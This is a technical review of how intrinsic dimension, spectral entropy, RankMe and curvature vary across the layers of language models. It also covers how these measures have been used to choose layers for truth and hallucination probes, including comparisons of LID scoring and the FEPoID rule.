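RankMe is a close relative. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, applied the same formula to singular values, which are proportional to the standard deviations $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ if the cloud is centred. Suppose that three directions have variances of 4, 1 and 1:

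| Measure | Shares | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | Uses the variances directly | 2.00 |
| Exponential of spectral entropy | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 2.38 |
| RankMe | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.83 |

RankMe gives the highest value because taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so weak directions count for more. Published values from different formulas are therefore not interchangeable. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the effective rank, which RankMe computes, is never larger than the exponential of spectral entropy. In the example, however, the effective rank is larger.

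Schulte and Rügamer plotted spectral entropy alongside the GRIDE estimates, and the two curves looked very similar. Both rose steeply in the early layers and fell later. They found a similar match in image-recognition networks and propose reading the ID curve as a sign of how variance spreads over linear directions. On this reading, a rising curve is not puzzling, because spectral entropy, unlike true dimension, can rise through a Lipschitz layer. In the invented strip, for example, the effective number of directions rises from almost exactly one to two.

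But the two measures can disagree. Points on a ring and points filling a disc both have equal variance in two directions, so $e^S$ is two for both, but the ID is one for the ring and two for the disc. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in the sentences they gave to language models, the ID estimate fell, while the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance rose. That number grew in proportion to the number of entries in the model's vectors and was in the thousands for large models, whereas the ID stayed in the tens.

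This experiment does not directly test the match that Schulte and Rügamer found, because a 99% cut-off counts many directions with very little variance, which hardly affect spectral entropy. Shuffling also expanded the set of possible final words from 50 job names to several hundred words. Osman and colleagues found that a larger set of final words lowers the ID when nearest neighbours share the same word, so this may explain part of the fall. Still, linear spread rose while ID fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two always measure the same thing. The curves are similar when these networks process ordinary text, but they may not be for other inputs.

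Garrido and colleagues developed RankMe to choose training settings for image models without using labels. Across 110 models, they found that a high RankMe value was necessary for good performance but did not guarantee it. On a dataset of car photographs, one family of models did not perform best at the highest rank. They recommend comparing only models trained with the same method, because other things also affect performance. Their experiments did not test comparisons between layers of one language model.

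### Curvature, and what each statistic misses

Trajectory curvature describes the order of the tokens, which the other statistics ignore. Let $z_1, \dots, z_T$ be the activations of one prompt's tokens at a single layer, and let $v_k = z_{k+1}-z_k$ be the step from one token to the next. The curvature is the average angle between successive steps:

$$\bar C = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-2}\arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}\right)$$

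A straight path has a curvature of 0°, and a path that turns a right angle at every token has a curvature of 90°. If the tokens' activations were unrelated, the average curvature would be about 120°. Three random points in a high-dimensional space are almost equally far apart, so they form a nearly equilateral triangle, and a path along its sides turns by about 120° at each corner.

*Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, average curvature falls steadily until about layer 23. Around that layer, curvature at a token also best predicts how uncertain the model is about the next one. Middle-layer curvature thus carries some information about the model's uncertainty over the next word, but a model can be sure of the next word in a false statement.

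None of these statistics depends on which statements are true. Each also stays the same under certain changes to the cloud itself. A few very large coordinates can distort all of them, which is a practical concern because individual coordinates in language models can be thousands of times larger than the rest.

| Statistic | Changes that leave it the same | Effect of a very large coordinate |
|---|---|---|
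| Estimated ID | Scaling, shifting or rotating the whole cloud; changes in directions much thinner than the distance between neighbours | None if the coordinate is the same for every prompt; if it varies widely, it dominates the distances and can hide other directions |
| Spectral entropy and RankMe | Scaling or rotating the cloud; rearranging the points without changing the variance along each direction | Without centring, even a constant coordinate pulls the effective number of directions towards one; with centring, only a varying one does |
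| Curvature | Scaling, shifting or rotating the path; making steps longer or shorter without turning them | None if the coordinate is constant; if it varies widely, most turns come out near 0° or 180° |

Centring means subtracting the average activation before computing spectral entropy. Schulte and Rügamer centred their activations so that shifting them all by the same amount would not affect the entropy. Spectral entropy results are hard to interpret if a paper doesn't report whether the activations were centred.

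### The usefulness of middle layers and the dip in entropy

Skean and colleagues used these statistics to explain why middle layers are often more useful than the last one. They tested the activations from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as sorting customer questions by intent, detecting toxic comments and judging whether two sentences mean the same. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle. This is solid evidence against reading the last layer by default, but weaker evidence about truth probes, because none of the 32 tasks was about truth or deception.

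They also measured spectral entropy across the tokens of a single prompt, which they call prompt entropy. In Pythia models, it dipped sharply in the middle layers, where task performance was best. In BERT, which reads text in both directions, it changed little across layers. Within Pythia-410M, prompt entropy and curvature were both strongly related to task scores. But Pythia-410M has only 24 layers, and almost any two smooth curves that each bend once in the middle will be strongly correlated across them. The correlation therefore doesn't show that lower entropy makes a layer more useful.

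The dip seems to contradict Schulte and Rügamer, whose entropy curve is high where this one is low. Both curves come from the same formula, but Schulte and Rügamer applied it to the last tokens of many prompts, while Skean and colleagues applied it to all the tokens of one prompt. A single prompt's cloud includes its first token, which causes the dip.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied the special token that many models place at the start of every prompt. Early in the network, its vector suddenly becomes a thousand to ten thousand times longer. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the other tokens, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. They proved that the largest direction's share of the total is at least

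$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the effective number of directions is 100. If the first vector grows to length 1,000, then $M$ is a million, $R$ is 99, and the effective number drops to about 1.001, even though the other 99 vectors haven't changed. Centring the cloud would not help much, because one point would still be extremely far from the rest.

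Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause by intervening in Llama-3-8B. They removed what the feed-forward part of the first layer adds to the opening token, so the token's vector stayed about as long as the others. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the vector grows in several stages, they had to block every stage to remove the dip completely.

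They interpret the dip as a phase in which the model compresses information, and note that probes tend to do best during it. When they trained linear probes on school science questions, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% depth. But when they decoded the model's own answer to the same questions from each layer, accuracy barely improved until about halfway and then kept rising towards the end. So a probe can work best at a different depth from the one where the model has its answer ready.

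The link between compression and good probing layers is much less certain than the cause of the dip. The opening token's vector can be large enough to lower the entropy without any compression of the tokens that carry the content, and a probe on the last token does not read that vector. In Pythia-410M, the opening token's vector grows at layer 5 whatever the prompt is about, so the timing of the dip probably doesn't help in choosing a layer either.

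## What peaks and valleys in the curve have been found to mark

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the curve of estimated intrinsic dimension (ID) does not track true dimension. Even if they are right, the curve could still help in choosing a layer, as long as its peaks and valleys fall at the layers where the model's processing changes. Researchers looked for such a match first in image networks and then in language models. They disagree about whether abstract content appears at the peak or in the valley after it.

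### The hump in image networks

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) measured the intrinsic dimension of representations in 14 networks trained to name the object in a photograph. It rose in the early layers and then fell towards the output. In 13 of the 14 networks, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the layers. The curve was almost flat in a network with random weights, so the peak comes from training.

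To explain the rise, Ansuini and colleagues used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and had shown no initial rise in its curve. They brightened each image by a random amount, the same for all its pixels. This stretched the cloud of images along one direction, and its estimated ID dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still classified 98% of digits correctly, but its curve rose before it fell. The early layers had presumably removed the differences in brightness, so that the other differences between the digits affected the estimate again. Similarly, the width of the thin strip affected the estimate only after a layer had stretched it.

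The fall in ID towards the output seemed to be associated with learning the categories. Networks with a lower ID in their last hidden layer made fewer errors on new photographs (the correlation between ID and error rate was 0.94). When Ansuini and colleagues trained the digit network on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorise, the ID rose in the second half of the network instead of falling.

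An image classifier can discard everything about a photograph except its category, but a language model has to predict the next word, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern in its last layers. Joshi and colleagues found only a weak and variable link between final-layer ID and accuracy in language models, and the link disappeared when they counted only models that beat the baseline.

### Abstract content in the valley

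*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but mainly ones trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the ID rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the network. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. The two larger image models had an early peak, a valley at 30% to 40% depth, and a second, shallower peak.

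To locate abstract content, Valeriani and colleagues took data with known categories and measured how often a point's nearest neighbours belong to its own category:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{number of the } k \text{ nearest neighbours of } i \text{ with the same label as } i}{k}$$

For proteins, the label was a group of distant evolutionary relatives whose sequences look very different. The overlap $\chi$ grew during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the low plateau after it, and fell to about 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For photographs from 300 categories, the overlap was highest at around 40% depth, close to the valley, where it reached 0.35 in the largest model. Valeriani and colleagues therefore proposed using the layers where the ID reaches a minimum after its first peak, which can be found without labels.

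The analysis of language models was only preliminary and used sentences from film reviews, labelled by sentiment. GPT-2 XL had no second peak like the one in the larger image models. In Llama-2-70B, the ID curve had three peaks and two valleys, and neighbouring representations shared a sentiment label most often at the first valley, 30% of the way through the layers. The Llama result agrees with the protein and image results, but it covers only one model and one type of label.

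### Abstract content at the peak

Cheng and colleagues studied language on a much larger scale and reached a different conclusion. They measured five 32-layer models (OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B) on novels, Wikipedia and the Pile. In every model except OPT, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to 23. The peak was lower for the novels, but it began at nearly the same layer for all three collections.

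Two controls suggest that the peak depends on processing language. Shuffling the words kept the intrinsic dimension (ID) low throughout the network, and an untrained model had no peak. During Pythia's training, the ID rose at every layer and the peak became more pronounced.

The vocabulary effect that Osman and colleagues described is unlikely to explain the shuffling result. Shuffling preserves how often each word occurs, and the passages could end anywhere, so the final words should have been about equally varied in both conditions. The neighbourhood scale $k$ is a possible concern, because Cheng and colleagues sometimes used different values for normal and shuffled text, such as 32 and 128 respectively for Llama on the novels. But for Pythia and OPT on the novels they used the same $k$ in both conditions, and normal text still had the higher peak.

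#### Information imbalance

A peak in ID does not show that a layer contains different information from the layers around it. To test that, Cheng and colleagues used information imbalance, which measures how well the neighbours at one layer predict the neighbours at another. For each passage $i$, we find its nearest neighbour $j$ at layer $A$. We then rank all the other passages by their distance from $i$ at layer $B$ and look up the rank of $j$. The imbalance is the average rank, rescaled:

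$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

With 10,000 passages, $\Delta$ is 0.0002 if every passage has the same nearest neighbour in both layers. If the two layers arrange the passages in unrelated ways, the average rank is about 5,000 and $\Delta$ is about 1. A $\Delta$ of 0.1 means an average rank of 500.

The result depends on the direction of comparison. Suppose layer $A$ arranges passages by topic and length, and layer $B$ by topic alone. Passages that are close at $A$ have similar topics, so they are also close at $B$, and $\Delta(A\to B)$ is low. But passages that are close at $B$ can differ greatly in length, so $\Delta(B\to A)$ is higher.

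The imbalance from each layer to the first layer peaked locally at about the same layer as the ID, though less clearly in OLMo. Passages that were neighbours at the ID peak had been far apart near the input, which suggests that the model had stopped grouping them by surface form. Cheng and colleagues also counted how many of the following layers each layer could predict with an imbalance of 0.1 or less. This count dipped at the ID peak, so the arrangement of the passages changed again afterwards.

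Different models arranged the passages in similar ways at their peaks. The imbalance between a layer of one model and a layer of another was often below 0.1 when both layers came from the high-ID phase. It was sometimes that low elsewhere, so two models can arrange the passages similarly without a high ID.

#### What probes could read

Cheng and colleagues trained probes on five tasks at every layer to find out what the layers contained. Two tasks covered surface features of a sentence, namely its length and which of 1,000 listed words it contained. The other three required a probe to detect two neighbouring words in the wrong order, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one.

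Accuracy on sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Accuracy on the three abstract tasks rose to or near its maximum within the peak, then stayed fairly level. In OPT, the peak and both changes came later. This is better evidence than a match in the other four models alone, because the OPT result could not be explained by abstract content appearing at a fixed depth.

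Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes for two practical tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and online comments as toxic or harmless. In all five models, accuracy again levelled off within the peak and remained high in later layers.

These results do not show that the peak is the best layer to probe. Cheng and colleagues call it an "approximate borderline" between layers where probes do poorly and layers where they do fairly well. Once accuracy has levelled off, the highest score could come from almost any later layer. The borderline is also wide, because they count the peak as a range of layers, ending where the curve's descent begins to level out. A range from layer 7 to layer 20 covers more than 40% of the model, so a layer can easily fall "within the peak".

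The peak also does not mark where all grammatical information appears. Cheng and colleagues left out three tasks, on verb tense and on whether the subject and object were singular or plural, because probes did so well across the layers that the scores were uninformative. They suspected that the probes were using shortcuts in the data. Whether or not they were, finding the peak would not have helped a researcher read any of those properties.

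#### Carefully matched sentences

Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, found the peak again in six models, three of them new. They then compared sentences that differed in only one respect. One set joined four clauses with "and", while its partner joined the same clauses with "that", nesting each clause inside the one before it. The words were otherwise the same, including the last one.

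The two ID curves overlapped in the first layers. In five of the six models they separated at or just before the peak found with ordinary text, and from there on the nested sentences had the higher ID. This supports the idea that models process sentence structure at around that depth.

Other contrasts had different timing. Sentences with a clause in the middle ("The potters that the politicians advised were waiting") had a higher ID than sentences with the clause at the end, but usually only up to the peak. The order then reversed in four of the six models. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the final word matters, since it is inside the extra clause only when that clause comes last. For ambiguous sentences, the difference was small and had no clear relation to the peak. So the peak does not mark the same event for every contrast in grammar or meaning.

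### Why the two answers may both be right

Cheng and colleagues suggest that their disagreement with Valeriani and colleagues may come partly from their different methods. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence and looked for shared labels among nearest neighbours, while Cheng and colleagues used the last token's vector and trained classifiers.

The choice of test could produce the disagreement even within one model. Suppose that positive and negative reviews differ by a small but constant amount along one direction, while 20 other directions record topic, style and so on. A linear probe can separate the reviews using that one direction alone. But a review's nearest neighbours depend on all 21 directions, so a hostile review and an admiring one can be neighbours because they discuss the same film.

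Now suppose that later layers flatten 15 of the other directions. The reviews move closer together, so the small difference in sentiment becomes large compared with the distance between neighbours, and most neighbours have the same sentiment. The ID falls and $\chi$ rises, but the linear probe is no more accurate. On this account, information becomes readable by a probe at the peak, and in the valley it comes to dominate how the points are arranged.

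No experiment here has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the finding that accuracy on the abstract tasks stayed level after the peak although the neighbours kept changing. If it is right, someone planning to train a linear truth probe should give more weight to Cheng and colleagues' results, because their sentiment and toxicity tests also used linear probes. The valley would matter more for methods that compare an answer with its neighbours.

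A rule based on the valley in one model could still select the same relative depth as a rule based on the peak in another. The valley in Llama-2-70B was at 30% depth, and the peak in four of Cheng and colleagues' models ran from about 20% to 60%.

### Predicting brain responses

Researchers can test for abstract content with labelled sentences, or by finding which layer best predicts how a human brain responds to language. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used brain scans from three people who had each listened to 20 hours of podcasts. They ran the words of the podcasts through a language model and, for each layer, fitted a linear map from the activations to the response at each point in the brain. They scored each layer by how accurately it predicted responses to stories left out of the fitting.

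Layers with a higher ID tended to predict brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.85 across the layers of three OPT models after adjusting for the length of each model's vectors. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, layer 17 predicted brain activity best. It was also where the model's ability to predict the next word began to improve sharply. Cheng and Antonello conclude that the model first builds a rich description of the text and then narrows it to a prediction.

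Any two curves that rise and then fall tend to be correlated, though, and the result isn't specific to ID. Cheng and Antonello also counted the linear directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. Within individual models, this simpler measure's average correlation with the brain scores was 0.86 to 0.96, about the same as ID's 0.85 to 0.96.

Pythia's training history provides better evidence. The layer with the highest intrinsic dimension (ID) changed during training and settled at layer 13, which was also the layer that best predicted brain activity. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the number of layers alone can't determine where the peak falls.

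The follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, covers nine models, three of which process recorded speech. Across all nine, the correlation with the brain scans was lower, at 0.72, and the correlation with electrode recordings was 0.43. The layer with the highest ID was usually the best predictor or the layer next to it, and was never more than five layers away.

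This study also tested whether a high ID is enough for features to predict brain responses. The researchers transformed random word vectors into features with a high ID but no knowledge of language. Even when the ID exceeded 150, the correlation between predicted and actual brain responses was only about 0.04, while the best layers of the trained models exceeded 0.1 with a lower ID. Training one layer of a speech model to predict brain scans raised both the layer's ID and the amount of meaning that probes could read from it. A high ID therefore seems to be a by-product of learning rich features, not the reason those features are useful.

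The best layers are not always at the peak, even for predicting brain responses. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) examines how well image captions predict responses in the brain's visual areas, and finds that the best layers come after the high-ID phase.

### When the model settles on an answer

Reading a sentence's grammar or tone is different from answering a question about the world. Joshi and colleagues gave 28 models multiple-choice questions and tested at which layer the answer emerged. At each layer, they applied the model's final output step directly to the last token's activation, skipping the remaining layers, and checked whether the correct option ranked first.

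In many of the models, accuracy stayed low for the first part of the network and then jumped. On science questions, the sharpest rise always followed a peak in ID. But this peak was in the output of each layer's feed-forward part, whereas accuracy was measured from the residual stream, which probes usually read. The residual stream's ID changed more smoothly, so a researcher who plots it may find no sharp peak to match with the jump.

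In the larger Pythia models, by contrast, accuracy on simple arithmetic began to rise just after the ID of the residual stream reached a low point. So the answer emerged after a peak in one experiment and after a valley in the other, though the two experiments measured different vectors. Joshi and colleagues claim only a correlation between ID and decisions. Their test may also place an answer in too late a layer, because an earlier layer can contain the answer in a form that the final output step can't decode.

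Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, looked at the arrangement of the questions themselves. They gave models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects in three ways: with no examples, with up to five solved examples in the prompt, and after further training on such questions. In Llama-3-8B the ID peaked near layer 16 every time, but its height varied:

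| Condition | Highest ID |
|---|---|
| No examples | 14 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 16.5 |
| Further training, no examples | 21 |

The height of a peak depends on the prompt and training as well as the questions, so comparing heights between studies is not very informative unless all three match.

Doimo and colleagues then clustered the activations and scored how well the clusters matched the subjects and the answers, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning a perfect match. With five examples in the prompt, the clusters matched the subjects best (0.82) at around layer 3 or 4, more than ten layers before the ID peak. Abstract information can therefore be prominent long before the peak, at least when the prompt contains examples from the same subject.

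Clusters that matched the answer letters (A, B, C or D) appeared only after the peak. The score for this match rose to about 0.25 in the second half of the network in the model with further training, but stayed below 0.05 in the model given examples in the prompt, even though the two versions answered about equally well. The model can evidently choose the right letter without forming a clear cluster for each letter, so a search for clusters would have missed information the model was using.

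The peak may not be essential to this sequence, because Llama-2-7B had no ID peak and its clusters still changed in much the same way in the middle of the network.

### Three events that need not share a layer

These studies use "peak" and "valley" to locate different things: the first layer where a probe can decode a property reasonably well, the layer where the probe scores highest, and the layer after which the model's answer no longer changes. Suppose a probe for whether an answer is correct starts to work at layer 10 and does best at layer 18, and the model's answer stops changing at layer 24. An ID peak at layer 14 would be fairly near all three layers but would not match any of them.

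Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the gaps can be large for school science questions. Detecting an error early and finding when the model commits to it would require reading different layers.

There is good evidence that a rise in ID often accompanies a shift from surface form to more abstract content in language models. It comes from several research groups, many models and different kinds of test, and the controls show that the pattern develops through training. The evidence is much weaker that a particular point on the curve marks the best layer for a particular label. The best layer was sometimes at the peak and sometimes after it, and it was well before the peak when the label was the subject of an exam question.

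None of the studies tested belief. Most of the labels in Cheng and colleagues' study describe the text itself, such as whether a review is hostile or two words are in the wrong order. The text of "Canberra is the capital of Australia" doesn't show whether it is true, so the model has to supply that fact from its weights. If this takes extra layers, truth could become readable later than grammar or tone, and a peak that marks grammar and tone would come too early to locate truth. The multiple-choice studies come closest to testing belief because the models had to use what they had learned, and in those studies the answers emerged mostly after the peak. But a model's answer doesn't always show which option it believes is true, because it can pick "B" when the prompt asks for a wrong answer.

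## Choosing a layer by geometry for truth and hallucination probes

If truth becomes readable in slightly later layers than grammar or tone, we could choose a layer shortly after the peak of the ID curve. In 2024, Yin and colleagues proposed using the layer after the one where local intrinsic dimension (LID) is highest. Wang and colleagues found that the highest point is often a poor guide and proposed using the first substantial peak instead.

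Yin and colleagues use local intrinsic dimension (LID) both to choose the layer and to score the answers, without training a probe. Wang and colleagues use dimension only to choose the layer, then train a probe there on labelled answers.

### Scoring answers by their local dimension

Yin and colleagues reason that human language is highly structured, so the activations it produces should have a low LID. When a model invents an answer, they argue, the text mixes a human-written prompt with the model's continuation, so it should lie in a more complicated region of the space and have a higher LID.

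To test the idea, they gave a model the first half of a correct answer and let it write the rest. For a question about who played the title role in the Flint films, the reference answer is James Coburn, and the model's own answer was John Cusack. Given "James", the model continued with "Garner", producing a mixed answer. The LID at the last token was 4.79 for the reference, 5.05 for the model's own answer and 6.98 for the mixed answer. The mixed answer had the highest last-token LID in all five examples they print.

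Five examples are few, and the argument has a gap. When the model answers correctly, it is also adding machine text to a human prompt, so mixing alone should raise the LID of correct answers too. The hypothesis works only if the model's correct answers resemble human text more than its wrong ones do. Yin and colleagues assume this, but their examples compare the model's wrong answers with human references, not with its own correct answers.

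Their rule for choosing the layer adds up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer, finds the layer with the highest total and moves one layer further on:

$$\ell_{\text{LID}} = 1 + \arg\max_{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat d_k\big(x_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

They added the extra layer because of a pattern in their plots. Detection scores rose and fell across the layers much as the total LID did, but one or two layers later. They suggest that the model first gathers the information it needs, then takes another layer or two to turn it into a sign of truthfulness. Applying the rule requires no labels, but they chose the "+1" by looking at detection scores, which require them.

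They tested the method on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using four question sets. On the smaller model, without worked examples in the prompt, the plain MLE averaged an AUROC of 0.737, and GeoMLE, the version that extends the estimate to a radius of zero, averaged 0.746. The best competing method, semantic entropy, averaged 0.694. It samples several answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they disagree. On the larger model, GeoMLE scored 0.764 and semantic entropy 0.736.

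Yin and colleagues also trained a classifier on 3,000 labelled answers per question set, and it averaged only 0.614 on the smaller model. Trained probes scored much higher in later studies, so this result is weak evidence that LID beats probing.

### A local measure that works best when it is not local

Yin and colleagues found that detection kept improving as they used more neighbours, up to nearly the whole dataset. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that LID describes the surface immediately around an answer.

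When nearly every other answer counts as a neighbour, the formula measures something closer to how far an answer lies from the crowd. Suppose an answer near the middle of the cloud has five neighbours at distances of 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The MLE formula gives an LID of 1.7. Now suppose another answer lies well outside the cloud, and every distance is 10 greater:

| Answer | Distances to the five neighbours | LID |
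|---|---|---|
| Near the middle | 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 1.7 |
| Far outside | 14, 15, 16, 18, 20 | 4.1 |

The outlying answer has the higher LID because it is far from all the other answers, which makes its distances to them more nearly equal. A high LID may therefore mark an answer that differs from most of the others. It might differ because it is false, or because it rambles or stops at an odd word.

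Another of their results fits this reading. They estimated the LID of answers from one question set using neighbours from a different set, and the scores on the larger model stayed between 0.724 and 0.765. Yin and colleagues take this as a sign that the method generalises. But answers to reading-comprehension questions can be used to characterise the surface around a trivia answer only if both kinds of answer lie on the same surface. They can easily serve as reference points for measuring distance even if they don't.

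### Two later tests with scores near chance

Wang and colleagues used the LID detector as one of their baselines and chose the layer by the same rule. Its average AUROC was 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, which both studies used, the detector scored 0.499 and 0.497 on these models, compared with 0.771 on Llama-2-7B in the original study.

Cho and colleagues tested LID on nine models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and got scores between 0.51 and 0.58. For each model, they treated either high or low LID as the sign of a correct answer, whichever scored better. This meant no score could fall below 0.5, so 0.51 is practically no signal. A method that compares an answer's distance to the average correct answer and the average incorrect one scored between 0.78 and 0.94 on the same activations, so they contained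 information about correctness that LID did not detect.

Several differences between the studies could explain the collapse.

Yin and colleagues tested base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models as well as three sizes of GPT-2, which are base models. Instruction tuning does affect LID, which tended to rise in Llama-2-7B's activations as Yin and colleagues tuned the model. But LID scored only 0.51 to 0.58 on the GPT-2 models, so tuning can't be the whole explanation for the difference between the two studies' results.

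**Labels.** Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5 on ROUGE-L. This metric measures the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share, and in its usual form it penalises extra words. If the reference is "James Coburn" and the model writes "The actor in the title role was James Coburn", the score is 0.36, so the correct answer gets the label "false".

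In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) scored six hallucination detectors against two sets of labels, one from ROUGE-L and one from a language model acting as judge. The judge's labels agreed much better with human raters. One detector uses effective rank, a geometric measure related to RankMe. On Mistral's answers to questions from Google searches, that detector's AUROC fell from 0.925 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.678 with the judge's labels.

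Janiak and colleagues also found that wrong answers tend to be longer, even by the judge's labels. Effective rank had a correlation with answer length of 0.76 for Llama and 0.80 for Mistral. With examples in the prompt, length alone detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral, almost the same as effective rank (0.678 and 0.697). They did not test LID, but it picks out unusual answers, so it could easily benefit from differences in length too.

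Yin and colleagues partly address this by relabelling the answers to two question sets, using a language model to judge whether the reference answer implied the generated answer. With the new labels, the AUROC on Llama-2-7B was 0.735 for CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and 0.781 for TriviaQA, compared with 0.767 and 0.771 with the original labels, so word overlap did not produce the result. However, the new labels may still count against long answers. A correct answer with an added detail can fail this test too, because "James Coburn" does not imply "James Coburn, who was born in Nebraska".

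Reliance on length would also be consistent with the later failures. In the TruthfulQA data, a probe given only an answer's length scored 0.54, so a detector that relied on length would have had little useful signal. Wang and colleagues stopped every answer at 30 tokens, and Llama's answers often reached that limit, so their lengths varied little. Scoring the original Llama-2 answers by length alone would show how much LID adds beyond length.

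Cho and colleagues implemented LID with 20 neighbours instead of 500, which makes each estimate far noisier. They also gave the models ready-made answers to read instead of letting them write their own. Their result shows that LID fails in a different setting and doesn't refute the original numbers. Wang and colleagues came closer to the original setup by having the models write their own answers. Cutting each answer off after its first sentence raised the low scores only to 0.584 and 0.563, so the text that Llama adds after answering does not explain them.

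No single difference between the experiments explains all the results, and neither group repeated the original experiment exactly. But LID can't be a general sign of falsehood if it scores near chance across ten models and six question sets. The rule for choosing the layer could in principle still work, because a trained probe might do well at a layer where LID detects nothing. However, Wang and colleagues found little support for the rule, since the layer it chose performed well below the best one on average.

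### The first effective peak

Wang and colleagues noticed that the ID curve often has two peaks, one in the middle layers and a higher one near the end. They believe the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, and the late one appears because the model brings back details of wording before predicting the next token. Osman and colleagues caution that a sharp late peak can also arise from the number of different final words in the sample. Under either explanation, choosing the layer with the highest ID can lead to the wrong part of the network.

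The alternative from Wang and colleagues is the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension, or FEPoID. It has one setting, a look-ahead distance $w$, and works as follows:

1. Estimate the ID of the answers' activations at every layer with TwoNN.
2. List the peaks, meaning the layers with a higher ID than the layers on either side.
3. Starting with the earliest peak, look at the next $w$ layers, or as many as remain. Discard the peak if the ID rises at every step within that window and ends up higher than the peak itself.
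4. Probe the earliest peak that survives. If none does, use the earliest peak of all.

The third step is there to skip small bumps on the way up to a larger peak. Here is an invented curve for a model with 12 layers:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated ID | 8 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 21 | 17 |

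The peaks are at layers 2, 6 and 11. With $w = 3$, we check the three layers after each peak, starting with layer 2. The ID there is 10, 12 and 15, which rises at every step and ends above layer 2's ID of 11, so we discard layer 2. After layer 6 the ID is 16, 13 and 12, so FEPoID selects layer 6. Taking the highest ID would select layer 11, and moving one layer past it, as Yin and colleagues do, would select layer 12.

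A longer window does not always filter out more bumps. With $w = 7$, the window after layer 2 runs to layer 9. The ID falls again after layer 6, so it does not rise at every step in that window. The rule therefore selects the bump at layer 2.

Wang and colleagues used $w = 7$ for most models and $w = 3$ for the smallest. They report that detection scores hardly changed over a wide range of $w$, except on TriviaQA with answers cut off after one sentence, where longer windows did visibly better. Before relying on the rule with a new model, a researcher should still plot the curve and check that a small change in $w$ doesn't move the selected layer far.

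### FEPoID against six other rules

Wang and colleagues compared FEPoID with six other ways to choose a layer. Three need no labels and pick the layer with the highest ID, the highest RankMe or the lowest curvature. The other three train a probe at every layer and compare the results on a validation set of labelled answers kept out of training. One picks the layer with the lowest validation loss, which measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the labels. The other two use the gradient, which shows how to change the probe's weights to reduce the loss fastest. They pick the layer where the gradient is largest relative to the weights, or where it is most consistent.

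For question answering, they used five question sets, with 9,000 answers for training, 1,000 for validation and at least 7,400 for testing. They also tested summaries of news articles and other documents, where the probe had to detect whether a summary was faithful to its source. After each rule had chosen a layer, they trained the same kind of small neural network there. These are the average AUROCs when the probe reads the last token of the output:

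| Rule | Labels needed to choose? | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEPoID | No | 0.7253 | 0.8531 | 0.6080 | 0.7711 |
| Highest ID | No | 0.6843 | 0.8071 | 0.5997 | 0.7342 |
| Highest RankMe | No | 0.6860 | 0.7394 | 0.5924 | 0.7009 |
| Lowest curvature | No | 0.6970 | 0.8472 | 0.5708 | 0.7409 |
| Lowest validation loss | Yes | 0.7250 | 0.8457 | 0.5910 | 0.7116 |
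| Largest relative gradient | Yes | 0.6879 | 0.7713 | 0.5767 | 0.7297 |
| Most consistent gradient | Yes | 0.6028 | 0.7436 | 0.5501 | 0.7098 |

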